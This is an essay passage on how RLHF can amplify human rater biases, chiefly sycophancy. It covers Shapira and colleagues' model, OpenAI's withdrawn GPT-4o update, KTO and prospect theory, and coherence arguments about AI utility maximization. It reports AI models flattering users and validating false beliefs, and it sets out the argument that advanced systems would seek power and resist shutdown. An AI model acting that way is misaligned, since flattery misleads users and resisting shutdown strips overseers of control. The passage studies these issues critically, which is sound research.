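It is easiest to start with the reward already in place. With the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, the ideal result of training has a known form:

new probability of an answer = old probability × exp(s × reward) / Z

Here s is the optimization strength, which sets how hard training pushes toward reward, and Z is whatever number makes the new probabilities add up to 1. (Shapira and colleagues write β for the strength, but it has nothing to do with the beta that measures how reliably a person chooses.)

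Suppose a user states a false belief, and 30% of the original model's answers agree with it while 70% correct it. The reward model gives every agreeing answer a 1 and every correcting answer a 0.5. With s = 2, the agreeing answers have a total weight of 0.3 × e² = 2.22, and the correcting answers have 0.7 × e¹ = 1.90. The share of answers that agree rises from 30% to 2.22/(2.22 + 1.90), or about 54%.

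Under the Bradley-Terry formula, developers would infer a reward gap of 0.5 from raters who prefer the agreeing answer 62% of the time. Training can amplify this mild preference. With s = 4, the trained model agrees in 76% of its answers, and with s = 10 it agrees in 98%.

Shapira and colleagues prove a general version of this. For any behavior, training changes the average amount of it in answers to a prompt by its covariance with exp(s × reward) among the original model's answers, divided by Z. The behavior becomes more common exactly when that covariance is positive, meaning that answers with more of the behavior tend to have a higher exp(s × reward).

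If an answer either shows the behavior or doesn't, the change is p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀)/Z. Here p is the original share of answers that show it, and m₁ and m₀ are the average exponentiated rewards with and without it. In the example, 0.3 × 0.7 × (7.39 − 2.72)/4.12 = 0.24, the rise from 30% to 54%. The product p × (1 − p) is small when the original model almost never agrees. If only 1% of its answers had agreed with the false claim, the same training would have raised that share to 2.7%, so a model that almost always rejects a false claim before training has some protection.

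The exponential gives great weight to rare answers with very high rewards. Suppose that nine in ten agreeing answers have a reward of 0 and the tenth has a reward of 3, perhaps because it is unusually charming. Their average reward is 0.3, below the 0.5 for corrections. Light training, with s = 0.1, lowers agreement from 30% to 29.7%, but training with s = 2 raises it to 87%. A developer who looked only at average rewards, or tested only a lightly trained model, would wrongly expect stronger training to reduce agreement.

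Developers can also use a reward model without further training, through a method called best-of-N, in which the language model writes N answers and the one with the highest score is kept. With rewards of 1 for agreeing answers and 0.5 for the others, an agreeing answer is kept whenever at least one of the N answers agrees, so agreement rises from 30% with one answer to 76% with four and 94% with eight.

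Whether the reward favors agreement depends on how raters judge pairs in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them. If the Bradley-Terry formula describes the raters correctly, the average reward is higher for agreement than for correction exactly when the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer, averaged over these pairs, are positive. A majority for agreement in most pairs isn't enough. For example, if raters prefer the agreeing answer by 60 to 40 in nine pairs out of ten but reject it by 99 to 1 in the tenth, the average is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so correction has the higher average reward.

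None of this depends on why raters lean toward agreement. Shapira and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Sharma and colleagues that people tend to prefer answers that match the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness. A rater may think agreement is kinder, or may share the user's false belief. Neither is clearly a cognitive bias, since the first may be good manners and the second is ignorance. A shared false belief would do the most harm when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, so Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that models trained on such ratings are more sycophantic than those trained on ratings from independent raters.

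### Reward models and a withdrawn update

Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favor agreement with a mistaken user. They adapted factual questions from existing tests in two ways. In one version, the user suggests a wrong answer but admits to being unsure. In the other, the user objects to the model's first answer and asks if it is sure. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and the reward models scored them all. The answers that endorsed the mistake had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts.

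They then tried best-of-N selection on answers from a different model. A larger N increased sycophancy on the prompts where the reward favored agreement and reduced it on the others. A model was also more sycophantic after RLHF than before. The theory correctly predicts the direction of the best-of-N results, but no human raters took part. Because the experiments start from finished reward models, they can't show that biased raters were the cause. A reward model that is bad at telling which answer is true could also favor agreement.

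Some evidence comes from a real product. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025, and had begun to restore the previous version by April 28. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the combined changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings sometimes favor agreeable answers. ChatGPT users rate the answers to their own prompts, the arrangement that Shapira and colleagues expect to be worst. But OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and wrote that other changes, such as how the model used memory, may have contributed.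 The company did not report an experiment that separated the causes.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI tried it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive results from users. It later called this the wrong decision. A trial that measures users' approval can't reveal a fault in a reward built from users' approval, so adding more users would not have helped, just as adding more students would not have corrected the die experiment.

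In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to revise how it uses feedback so that long-term satisfaction would count heavily. This could work if people come to regret being flattered. But OpenAI would also have to decide which of a person's judgments to trust, and it can't decide that from the ratings alone.

### Correcting the reward

Once developers know about a particular bias, they can subtract it from the reward. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that stops training from increasing agreement with false beliefs, meaning the one that keeps the resulting model as close as possible to the model ordinary RLHF would produce. The correction lowers the reward of every agreeing answer by (1/s) × ln(m₁/m₀), or by nothing if that number is negative. In the first example this is ½ × ln(e²/e¹) = 0.5, which exactly eliminates the reward gap and leaves agreement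 at 30%.

To apply the correction, developers need a reliable way to detect agreement and to know which of the user's beliefs are false. Shapira and colleagues have not tested their version. They report that Papadatos and Freedman (2024) reduced sycophancy by subtracting a similar signal from the reward during best-of-N selection.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, address many biases at once. Instead of using the same beta throughout, Horter and colleagues ask a language model to judge how likely it is that a cognitive bias affected the rater's choice, and they set beta separately for each comparison:

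beta = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (θ − D)))

D is the judge's estimate, from 0 to 1. θ is the threshold around which beta starts to fall, and k sets how sharply it falls. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, for example, a comparison's beta is 0.982 if its D is 0.1 and 0.018 if its D is 0.9. The estimate depends on the rater's answer as well as the question, so a rater who gets the Linda problem right keeps a high beta.

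Horter and colleagues tested the method on two data sets that researchers had designed to elicit biases. CogBias has about 30,000 test cases and BRU has 205 questions. They turned each case into a pair, with one correct answer and one that shows the bias. They had no human raters and instead simulated biased ones, usually by marking the biased answer as preferred three times for every time they marked the correct one. Before any training, the language model gave the correct answer to 42.4% of the CogBias test questions. After training, the results depended on the mix of labels and on beta:

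| Biased labels per correct label | Correct answers with beta fixed at 1 | Correct answers with beta set for each comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Other fixed values of beta did about as badly at 3 to 1, and so did random values. A fixed beta can't help because, if three labels favor the biased answer and one favors the correct answer, lowering beta for all four leaves the biased answer ahead. The correct answer comes out ahead only if its label's beta is more than three times that of each biased label. With the example values above, the three biased labels have a combined weight of 0.054, against 0.982 for the correct one.

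Because beta lies between 0 and 1, the method can weaken a label but never reverse it. If every rater made the same mistake about a question, lowering beta would leave the reward model with only a weak signal, toward the wrong answer. A quarter of the simulated labels were correct, but real raters may supply a smaller share on the questions where a bias is strongest.

The results also depend heavily on how well the judge recognizes each bias. For the 21 kinds of bias in CogBias that the judge recognized more than 85% of the time, the method raised the share of correct answers by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed beta. For the four that it recognized less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most 1 point. To get these results, Horter and colleagues used 20 labeled examples of each bias to find the kinds that the judge tended to get backwards, and reversed its verdicts on those.

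On the smaller BRU data set, the method gave correct answers 49.2% of the time, compared with about 9–10% for fixed values of beta. The method scored 8.3 percentage points higher than the untrained model, but the test had only 21 questions and this difference was not statistically significant. The judge for BRU, ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking, identified the biased answer 98% of the time. A judge that accurate could label the pairs by itself, and comparing the method with a model trained on the judge's labels would show whether the raters' labels add anything.

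The method depends on psychology because the researchers needed a list of known biases to build the data and to tell the judge what to look for. But every question in the two data sets has a designated right answer. When someone asks an assistant for advice on a difficult conversation with a parent, there may be no agreed right answer, and a judge that discounts the rater's choice as biased may be discounting the rater's values. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism and respond that they discount choices only where long-running experiments have found people to be less rational. This restriction is reasonable but hard to apply outside questions like the Linda problem.

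### Prospect theory as a training loss

Another line of research builds human bias into the training formula. Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979 and extended in 1992, describes how people choose among gambles. It replaces the outcome values and probabilities in expected utility with distorted versions.

The value function measures each outcome as a gain or loss from a reference point. Using the median figures from the 1992 experiments, its typical form is x^0.88 for a gain of x and −2.25 × x^0.88 for a loss of x. The exponent makes each extra dollar count for less, and the factor of 2.25 represents loss aversion. A gain of $100 has a value of 57.5, and a loss of $100 has a value of −129.5. If probabilities are not distorted, a person with these values would refuse a coin toss to win or lose $100, and would risk the $100 only if they could win at least about $251.

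Probability weighting describes people's tendency to give too much weight to extreme outcomes and too little to moderate ones. In an example from *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025), a gamble pays $100 with a probability of 20% and $50 with a probability of 60%, so the chance of winning at least $50 is 80%. Suppose a person perceives the 80% correctly but treats the 20% chance of $100 as if it were 30%. The weight on $50 is then 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, which is less than its actual probability of 0.6.

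In *KTO* (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) turned the value function into a training loss, the quantity that training minimizes. The method's main practical advantage is that each answer only needs to be marked good or bad. An older method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the language model without a separate reward model but needs pairs of answers with a preference between them.

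In KTO, a change in the probability that the model gives an answer takes the place of winning or losing money. The outcome is ln 2, or 0.69, if training has doubled that probability, and −0.69 if training has halved it. The reference point is an estimate of the average outcome over the model's own answers. Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the power curve with an S-shaped logistic curve because the power curve made training unstable.

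With a reference point of 0 and the steepness of the curve set to 1, a good answer whose probability hasn't changed has a value of 0.50. Doubling its probability raises the value to 0.67, and multiplying it by eight raises the value to 0.89, so further increases add less and less value. Halving the probability lowers the value to 0.33. For bad answers, the value rises as the probability falls. Training minimizes the loss by increasing the total value.

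Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO did as well as DPO or better on models from 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. On school-level math problems, switching from DPO to KTO raised one model's score from 40.0% to 53.5%. In another test, KTO still outperformed DPO after the researchers threw away 90% of the good answers. They also showed that DPO and a version of another common method already fit a general template derived from prospect theory, but concluded that no single loss of this type is best in every case.

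Liu and colleagues, two of whom had worked on KTO, later applied prospect theory to the question of why online training generally works better than offline training, though it is slower and more expensive. In online training, the model writes new answers as it learns and a scoring system rates them. In offline training, it learns from a fixed collection of answers, often written by other models. One earlier explanation is that online training covers the possible answers better.

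Liu and colleagues propose that training works best when answers are sampled according to how likely people perceive the model is to produce them. The current model's answers come closer to this perceived distribution than another model's do. The two main online methods also include "clipping", which limits how much one training step can change the probability of each piece of text. Engineers introduced clipping to keep training stable, but Liu and colleagues prove that it is a special case of a sampling rule that imitates human probability weighting.

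Liu and colleagues then made two changes to offline training. These methods measure the model's progress against a reference copy, which normally stays fixed in offline training. They instead regularly replaced the copy with the model's previous version. They also clipped the changes in probability before calculating the loss. On a test of following instructions, online training had scored 1.3 to 1.6 times as high as offline training, and the two changes closed the gap. One offline method with these changes did as well as its online version and ran more than six times faster. In Chicago Booth's *AI Works Better When It's a Little Bit Human*, Ethayarajh reports that the developers of GLM-5, a Chinese coding model, have combined this approach with online training.

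### Explanation or inspiration

These gains are useful whatever causes them. They would be a stronger argument for using psychology if the methods worked because they match human perception, but the evidence for that is weak.

The shape of the curve clearly matters, which counts in KTO's favor. When Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the curve with a straight line, the score on a broad set of reasoning tasks fell from 52.6% to 6.1%. With a curve that bends the same way for gains and losses, the score fell to 43.2%. They also found that KTO's advantage over DPO was larger when people judged the answers than when a language model did, as one might expect if KTO were closer to how people assign value.

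But another explanation doesn't involve prospect theory. The S-shaped curve is nearly flat at both ends, so an example has little effect if the model has already moved far toward or away from it. Some of those examples are probably mislabeled, and ignoring them keeps the model from learning the errors. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest this themselves. A straight line wouldn't provide this protection, so both explanations predict the result of the experiment with the curve.

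Loss aversion offers a better test, because research on human psychology provides a specific number to try. KTO has separate weights for good and bad answers. Once training has separated the two, giving bad answers more weight would correspond to loss aversion. The weights are equal by default, so there is no loss aversion. When Ethayarajh and colleagues gave bad answers twice the weight of good ones, which is close to the human median of 2.25, the score on the reasoning tasks dropped to 30.5%, though a programming score rose slightly. They generally recommend giving good answers equal or somewhat greater total weight, but suggest the reverse for tasks such as preventing toxic output. The task is therefore a better guide to choosing the weights than the human median.

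Ethayarajh and colleagues left probability weighting out of KTO, reasoning that people never see the full range of a language model's possible answers, while Liu and colleagues made it central. Liu and colleagues could not measure how people perceive that range, so they assumed that people distort it as they distort the odds of winning money, which they list as a limitation. Most of their improvement came from updating the reference copy, but clipping, the change they derived from probability weighting, was necessary to close the rest of the gap.

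Liu and colleagues' experiments did not measure human perception either. A reward model labeled the answers for the instruction-following test, and GPT-4.1 judged the results. The method also worked on math problems, where a program can check the answer. With the changes, they could collect new answers 64 times less often, and accuracy stayed at about 59%. They suggest that human perception might still matter because the model reasons in human language. It seems more likely that the changes improve training for reasons that would hold even if no human read the answers. Chicago Booth calls the link to prospect theory "one possible explanation", which seems right.

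A direct test would measure how raters distort the probabilities of a model's answers, then compare a loss of that shape with equally stable losses of other shapes. Until somebody does this, the safest conclusion is that prospect theory suggested good formulas, which would have scored the same if an engineer had found them by trial and error.

### Experiments on the raters

Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell argued in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) that studying algorithms cannot settle some questions about alignment. If an AI system learns what people value by asking them, the outcome depends on their answers, and so on their biases and the limits of their knowledge. Their main example was debate, a proposed training method in which two AI systems argue about a question and a person decides who won. Debate can work only if judges tend to favor the honest side, and whether they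 do depends on the people judging. AI systems at the time could not argue well enough for a realistic trial, so Irving and Askell proposed experiments with people as both debaters and judges.

AI systems can now help with the judging. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind write that supervision becomes harder as a system's abilities outgrow the supervisor's, so their plan does not rely purely on human overseers. But if people still give some of the verdicts, researchers need to know how good those verdicts are, and they can't learn that from an algorithm's design.

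*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines ratings from real people, starting from a result in survey research. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that on several issues, people's answers to the same question at different times were only weakly related. Many respondents apparently had no opinion but gave an answer anyway, which survey researchers call a non-attitude. In other cases, people form a preference on the spot, and it changes with the wording or order of the options.

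If raters without opinions answer at random, they weaken the evidence of what the other raters prefer. Suppose half the raters pick answer A 90% of the time and the other half choose at random. A wins 70% of the comparisons, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives a reward gap of 0.85, compared with 2.20 from the raters with opinions alone. If the raters without opinions instead always pick the first answer on the screen or the longer one, they can also shift the reward toward answers that nobody had a reason to prefer.

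Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent raters in two data sets of human feedback. Removing the most inconsistent ones changed the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. These are large effects from a decision that most users of a data set would never hear about. The new verdicts aren't necessarily better, because inconsistent raters might differ from the others in their values as well as in how careful they are, and removing any group of raters can flip a close majority.

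Consistency checks also miss raters who understand the question differently. One person may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both can be consistent, and they may disagree about an answer even if they value the same things. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend rewriting the question if people interpret it differently, and modeling several groups of raters if their values differ. They accept that many ratings are sound, especially when one answer is plainly better. They mainly doubt ratings of harm, political neutrality and similar matters, where developers most need to know what people value.

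Survey designers have long had to worry about wording, who responds, and answers given to please the interviewer. In *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) treat RLHF as both a survey and a form of content moderation, in which developers decide what a system may say. They read OpenAI's technical reports, system cards and product documents from 2017 onward and found that developers disclose too little about RLHF for outsiders to assess deployed systems from the standpoint of people with different values. Without the raters' instructions and individual answers, outsiders cannot repeat Ghafouri and colleagues' check on the feedback used to train a commercial model.

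## From human inconsistency to whether AI systems maximize utility

Raters who contradict themselves are a problem for developers who train models on their answers. Many AI safety researchers have expected advanced AI systems to be free of such contradictions, and have drawn conclusions from this about what the systems would do. The philosopher Elliott Thornley sets out their argument in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), in order to attack it:

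1. Unless an agent can be described as maximizing expected utility, it is liable to pursue dominated strategies, which leave it worse off in some way it cares about and better off in none.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently advanced AI systems will act as if they maximized expected utility.

People who make this argument typically add that such systems would probably seek power and resources, and resist attempts to shut them down.

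Findings about human inconsistency could support either side of the debate over whether AI systems maximize expected utility. Supporters of the idea see the inconsistencies as flaws that a better reasoner would remove, while skeptics see people as examples of intelligent agents that don't maximize expected utility.

### Four axioms and two ways to break them

The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem says exactly when an agent's preferences over gambles fit expected utility. Independence and continuity are one axiom each, and the ordering condition combines two more:

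- Completeness: for any gambles X and Y, the agent finds X at least as good as Y, or Y at least as good as X.
- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.

Someone whose preferences violate transitivity can lose money through a cycle of trades that philosophers call a money pump. Suppose Ana prefers a concert ticket to a theater ticket, a football ticket to the concert ticket, and the theater ticket to the football ticket, and will pay $1 each time to swap her ticket for one she prefers. She starts with the theater ticket and pays a dealer $1 to swap it for the concert ticket, $1 to swap that for the football ticket, and $1 to swap that for the theater ticket. Ana now has the ticket she started with and $3 less, and the dealer can begin again.

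Some people have circular preferences. Amos Tversky reported this in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), after offering people pairs of gambles in which the larger prize came with a smaller chance of winning. Some people consistently chose the larger prize when the chances were close, but the better chance when they were far apart.

Three made-up gambles show how that produces a circle: a 30% chance of $5.00, a 34% chance of $4.60 and a 38% chance of $4.20. A person who ignores differences in probability of less than 5 percentage points picks the first over the second and the second over the third, but the third over the first. Tversky selected participants who had shown signs of this pattern in an earlier session, so his experiment shows that such circles exist but not how common they are.

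Independence is the condition that mixing the same third gamble into two options must not reverse a preference between them. Its best-known violation comes from a pair of choices that the French economist Maurice Allais devised in the 1950s. A random draw determines which column of the table applies.

| | 89% chance | 10% chance | 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safe option | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
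| First choice, risky option | $1 million | $5 million | Nothing |
| Second choice, safe option | Nothing | $1 million | $1 million |
| Second choice, risky option | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Many people take the safe option in the first choice and the risky one in the second. But within each choice, both options pay the same in the 89% column, and without that column the two choices are identical. No utility function fits this pattern, because if "nothing" has a utility of zero, the first answer requires 0.11 × u($1 million) to be greater than 0.10 × u($5 million), and the second requires it to be smaller.

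This pattern also allows a money pump. Suppose Ben holds the safe option from the second choice and pays $1 to swap it for the risky one. The dealer then checks whether the 89% column applies. If it does, Ben wins nothing and has lost his dollar. If it doesn't, Ben now has a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million. Like many people, he would rather have $1 million for certain, so he pays another $1 to swap back. Either way, he would have been richer if he had never traded. But he could protect himself without changing his preferences if he predicted that he would swap back and so refused the first trade, just as Beth used foresight to avoid the donut store.

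One could also argue that Ben is consistent. Winning nothing may feel worse after turning down a certain million. If "nothing, after refusing a million" is a different outcome from plain "nothing", then Ben may be maximizing a utility function that includes regret. Whether he has broken the axiom depends on how finely we describe the outcomes, and the axioms don't specify how finely to describe them.

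### What inconsistency costs people

Money pumps show that a person with certain preferences could lose money, but not that people actually do. Pothos and Pleskac (2022), in *Rethinking Rationality*, cite a 2016 review by Hal Arkes, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig for the claim that researchers lack evidence that people's actual incoherence leaves them worse off. Pothos and Pleskac infer that consistency with a mathematical theory may not be enough to make someone rational, and that researchers may also need to ask how well a way of deciding achieves the person's goals.

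A lack of evidence for costs doesn't show that there are none, but they might be small. Few people meet a dealer who knows their preferences and offers trades in the order needed to exploit them, and most would stop after paying twice for the same ticket. The person who ignores small differences in chances gives up about 6 cents of expected winnings when she picks the $5.00 gamble over the $4.60 one, but she avoids having to calculate the expected value of each.

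This matters to the second step of the argument, which assumes that a capable agent will have reason to remove its inconsistencies. If human inconsistencies do little harm, people have had little reason to remove them, and we can't infer from their persistence whether more harmful ones would also persist. An AI system that made millions of trades with strangers might meet many more people trying to exploit it than a person does. Its designers might then have good reason to fix flaws that a person can live with.

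Fixing a bias may not improve decisions overall. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) make this point about language models in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*.

### A utility function for any behavior

Even if an AI system did maximize expected utility, knowing that might not help us predict much about its behavior. In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that any behavior maximizes some utility function. For example, if a robot lies on the ground and twitches, every twitch is optimal under a utility function that rewards whatever the robot does, like the function that gave the daily smoker a reward of 1 for each cigarette.

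If every behavior fits the theory, the third step of the argument rules out no behavior, whether harmless or dangerous. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* draws the same conclusion. An agent could always have a utility function that ranks its actual history above every other possible history, so no record of behavior can show that the agent is incoherent.

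The axioms yield a prediction only if we also assume that the system cares about outcomes in the world, such as money or finished tasks, rather than about its own exact movements. Ana's trades look foolish only because we assume that she cares about tickets and dollars and gets no pleasure from trading. This assumption may well be true of many AI systems. If developers score a system on its results, training will tend to weed out strategies that waste effort by going in circles. But then the prediction depends much more on how the system was trained than on the axioms.

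Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies that Shah's point concerns what is logically possible, when the question is what is likely. Her example is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and later accepts a $1 discount that limits him to using the gym in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for morning classes he can't attend and a gym he could have used for $5.

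As far as an observer can tell, the program might simply like accepting offers. But if it prefers its user to have a gym membership, a better membership and more money, and merely weighs these preferences differently from one offer to the next, then it is wasting something it values. Grace describes three ways this could lead to change: the program could correct itself, its makers could correct it, or it could lose out to more consistent competitors.

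Grace also guesses that a corrected agent would pursue much the same goals as before, but more effectively because it would waste less. For example, an agent that is indifferent to buying a red ball at any price between 10 and 15 blue balls will probably settle on a fixed price, such as 12. It is unlikely to start to care intensely about one particular sequence of trades. Grace concludes that coherence pushes agents toward goal-directed behavior, but she doesn't claim to know how strongly. She notes that people are still incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years, and gives the Allais choices as an example.

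I think her argument requires the agent to have something like preferences inside it, apart from its behavior.

She illustrates the difference with two couples in parked cars. The first couple is enjoying the rest, and the second is stuck because one partner wants to go to the mountains and the other to the sea. Neither car is moving, but only the second couple has a reason to change what it is doing. Experiments would be needed to determine whether a language model contains anything comparable.

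### Agents that cannot compare everything

Thornley disputes the first step of the argument. He reviews the theorems that AI safety researchers have cited for it and finds that none of them establishes it. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem is not about dominated strategies. The "Dutch book" arguments do concern guaranteed losses, but they restrict only an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns dominated policies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

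The remaining arguments are money pumps, which have assumptions of their own. In a 2022 book, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson gave a money pump for each axiom. According to Thornley, Gustafsson's pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume that the agent's preferences are complete, so they don't apply to an agent with incomplete preferences.

An agent can lack a preference between two things in two ways. Suppose someone has no preference between two pots of $10. If we add a dollar to one pot, she will want that one, which shows that she was indifferent. Now suppose she has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. If we add a dollar to the egg, she may still have no preference. Thornley calls the second case a preferential gap, and an agent with such a gap violates the completeness axiom.

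The money pump for completeness exploits the preferential gap between the egg and the album. The egg's owner trades it for the album, which her preferences allow. She then pays a dollar to trade the album back for the egg. Her preferences allow this too, because a dollar is too little to make her prefer either option. She ends up with the egg she started with and one dollar less.

Thornley answers that she can follow a simple policy of never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. After giving up the egg, she refuses the egg minus a dollar and keeps the album. This doesn't go against her preferences, because she never preferred the egg minus a dollar to the album. Thornley shows that the policy protects an agent from every money pump for completeness, provided the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows which trades are coming, and can predict its own later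 choices.

A commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* found completeness a reasonable requirement and challenged Thornley to describe a powerful and economically useful system without it. The challenge is fair, since Thornley shows only that such an agent could avoid exploitation, not that anyone will build one. His agent also has to remember the options it has turned down, and after each refusal its later choices look more like those of an agent with a complete ranking. But the first step of the argument is that an agent without complete preferences is liable to lose out, and one policy that lets such an agent avoid losing out is enough to refute that.

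Preferential gaps may be common in people. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that a utility function is a poor description of what a person wants, for several reasons besides systematic bias:

- Some values have no common measure, so a single number imposes an exchange rate that the person never accepted.
- Reward functions that score one moment at a time can't express wishes about how events unfold, such as wanting to try each dish on a menu once.
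- People construct preferences from reasons and values, so the preferences are not the most basic facts about what matters to them.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also deny that an AI system has to maximize expected utility to be rational. They suggest building systems whose preferences are consistent within a particular task, without a single ranking of everything. They would have a general assistant aim to meet the standards of a good assistant, negotiated by the people affected, rather than satisfy the user's preferences. They cover many topics briefly and don't claim that their arguments are decisive. A designer who took their advice would still need a rule for what the system should do when two values conflict and there is no exchange rate between them. Thornley's policy prevents losses in such a case, but it doesn't determine whether the system should take the egg or the album.

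### Fitting utility functions to language models

Researchers can now test some of this by giving AI systems choices. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 18 open-source and 5 proprietary language models on 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They presented the descriptions in pairs, asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They then repeated the questions with the order of the options reversed.

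They then fitted a relative of the Bradley-Terry model, in which each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and an amount of noise σ(x):

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²))

Φ turns its input into a probability using the normal curve. If x has an average utility of 1, y has an average utility of 0, and both have a σ of 1, the formula predicts that the model will pick x about 76% of the time. Preferences are more coherent when such a formula predicts the choices more accurately.

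Larger models were more coherent on almost every measure. In the largest, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples of outcomes formed a circle like Ana's, whereas choices made by coin flip would produce circles in 25% of triples. The utilities that larger models assigned to gambles were also closer to the expected utilities of the prizes. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues could also predict a model's utilities from its internal activity, and did so better for larger models, which is some evidence for the internal preferences that Grace's argument requires.

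The comparison with people is less direct than it looks, because Tversky found circular preferences by choosing gambles that were close together and participants who were prone to the error. Random triples from a list of 500 varied events will mostly contain outcomes that are far apart, and people might rarely show circular preferences on those either. Reversing the order of the options also conceals one kind of inconsistency. A model that always answered "A" would appear indifferent between everything, even though its answers depended on the order, which is irrelevant.

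Larger models seem to have moved closer to expected utility in some respects, but closer to a human inconsistency in how they discount future rewards. Mazeika and colleagues offered models a choice between $1,000 now and a different amount after 1 to 60 months. Hyperbolic discounting described GPT-4o's choices closely, and it described larger models' choices better than smaller models'. Mazeika and colleagues take this as a sign that the models care about the long term, but hyperbolic discounters also reverse their plans as the date approaches, as Alice did at the donut store.

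Later work has reproduced the main finding. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to seven newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, in four areas (religions, animals, countries and policies). The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices, and at least 88.9% for every model in every area. As its title indicates, the paper is mainly about how such preferences can fail to act as incentives. An agent that ranks outcomes consistently when asked, but doesn't work harder for the ones it ranks higher, would not be the utility maximizer that the original argument predicts.

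### When models may decline to choose

A question that allows only "A" or "B" as an answer cannot show that a model has no preference. Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o would trade about 10 lives in the United States for one in Japan. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives in different countries. Its answers produced a ranking of countries when a four-point scale forced it to favor one side. When they used a five-point scale with a neutral option, GPT-4o consistently valued lives equally. Khan and colleagues conclude that a model's answers depend largely on how researchers ask.

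Other models also use a neutral option when offered one. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 language models answer "equal preference" or "depends" to questions about their preferences. Depending on the model, 48.2% to 100% of answers were neutral. The forced-choice method had recorded all such answers as preferences.

Researchers use forced choice because developers train models to avoid taking sides, so a neutral answer may hide a preference. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of preferences about films, defends forced choice on these grounds, though it accepts that the order of the options and small changes in wording can alter the answers. Similarly, a person who ticks "no opinion" on a survey may have no opinion or may not want to share it.

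These results bear on whether a model's preferences are complete. Mazeika and colleagues treated decisiveness as a sign of completeness, but a forced choice cannot reveal a preferential gap. The dollar test could, because when a model calls two outcomes equal, researchers can improve one slightly and ask again. A model that now picks the improved outcome was indifferent, while one that still answers "depends" may have the kind of gap Thornley describes.

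The inconsistencies that remain under forced choice may not be random either. If a model picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that it will pick A over C 84% of the time, and a broader family of models predicts at least 70%. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested this rule on gpt-oss-20b, using dilemmas from the Moral Machine, a collection of choices about whom a self-driving car should spare. It found that the violations are structured and that several rankings predict the model's choices better than a single ranking does.

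The paper also applies the rule to the formula that Mazeika and colleagues used, but that formula lets some outcomes be noisier than others, so the rule can fail even with a single ranking. For example, if A has an average utility of 2 and a σ of 10, while B and C have averages of 1 and 0 and almost no noise, the model will nearly always pick B over C but will pick A over C only 58% of the time. The better evidence for several rankings is therefore that they predict the choices more accurately.

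### Human biases in language models

Language models also reproduce some human biases. People are more willing to sacrifice one person to save several when the harm is impersonal, such as diverting a trolley, than when they must push someone onto the tracks. *A moral Turing test* found the same effect in two versions of GPT-3.5, an old model. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder reported that newer models preferred inaction to action more strongly than people did. Most of the models also leaned toward answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice.

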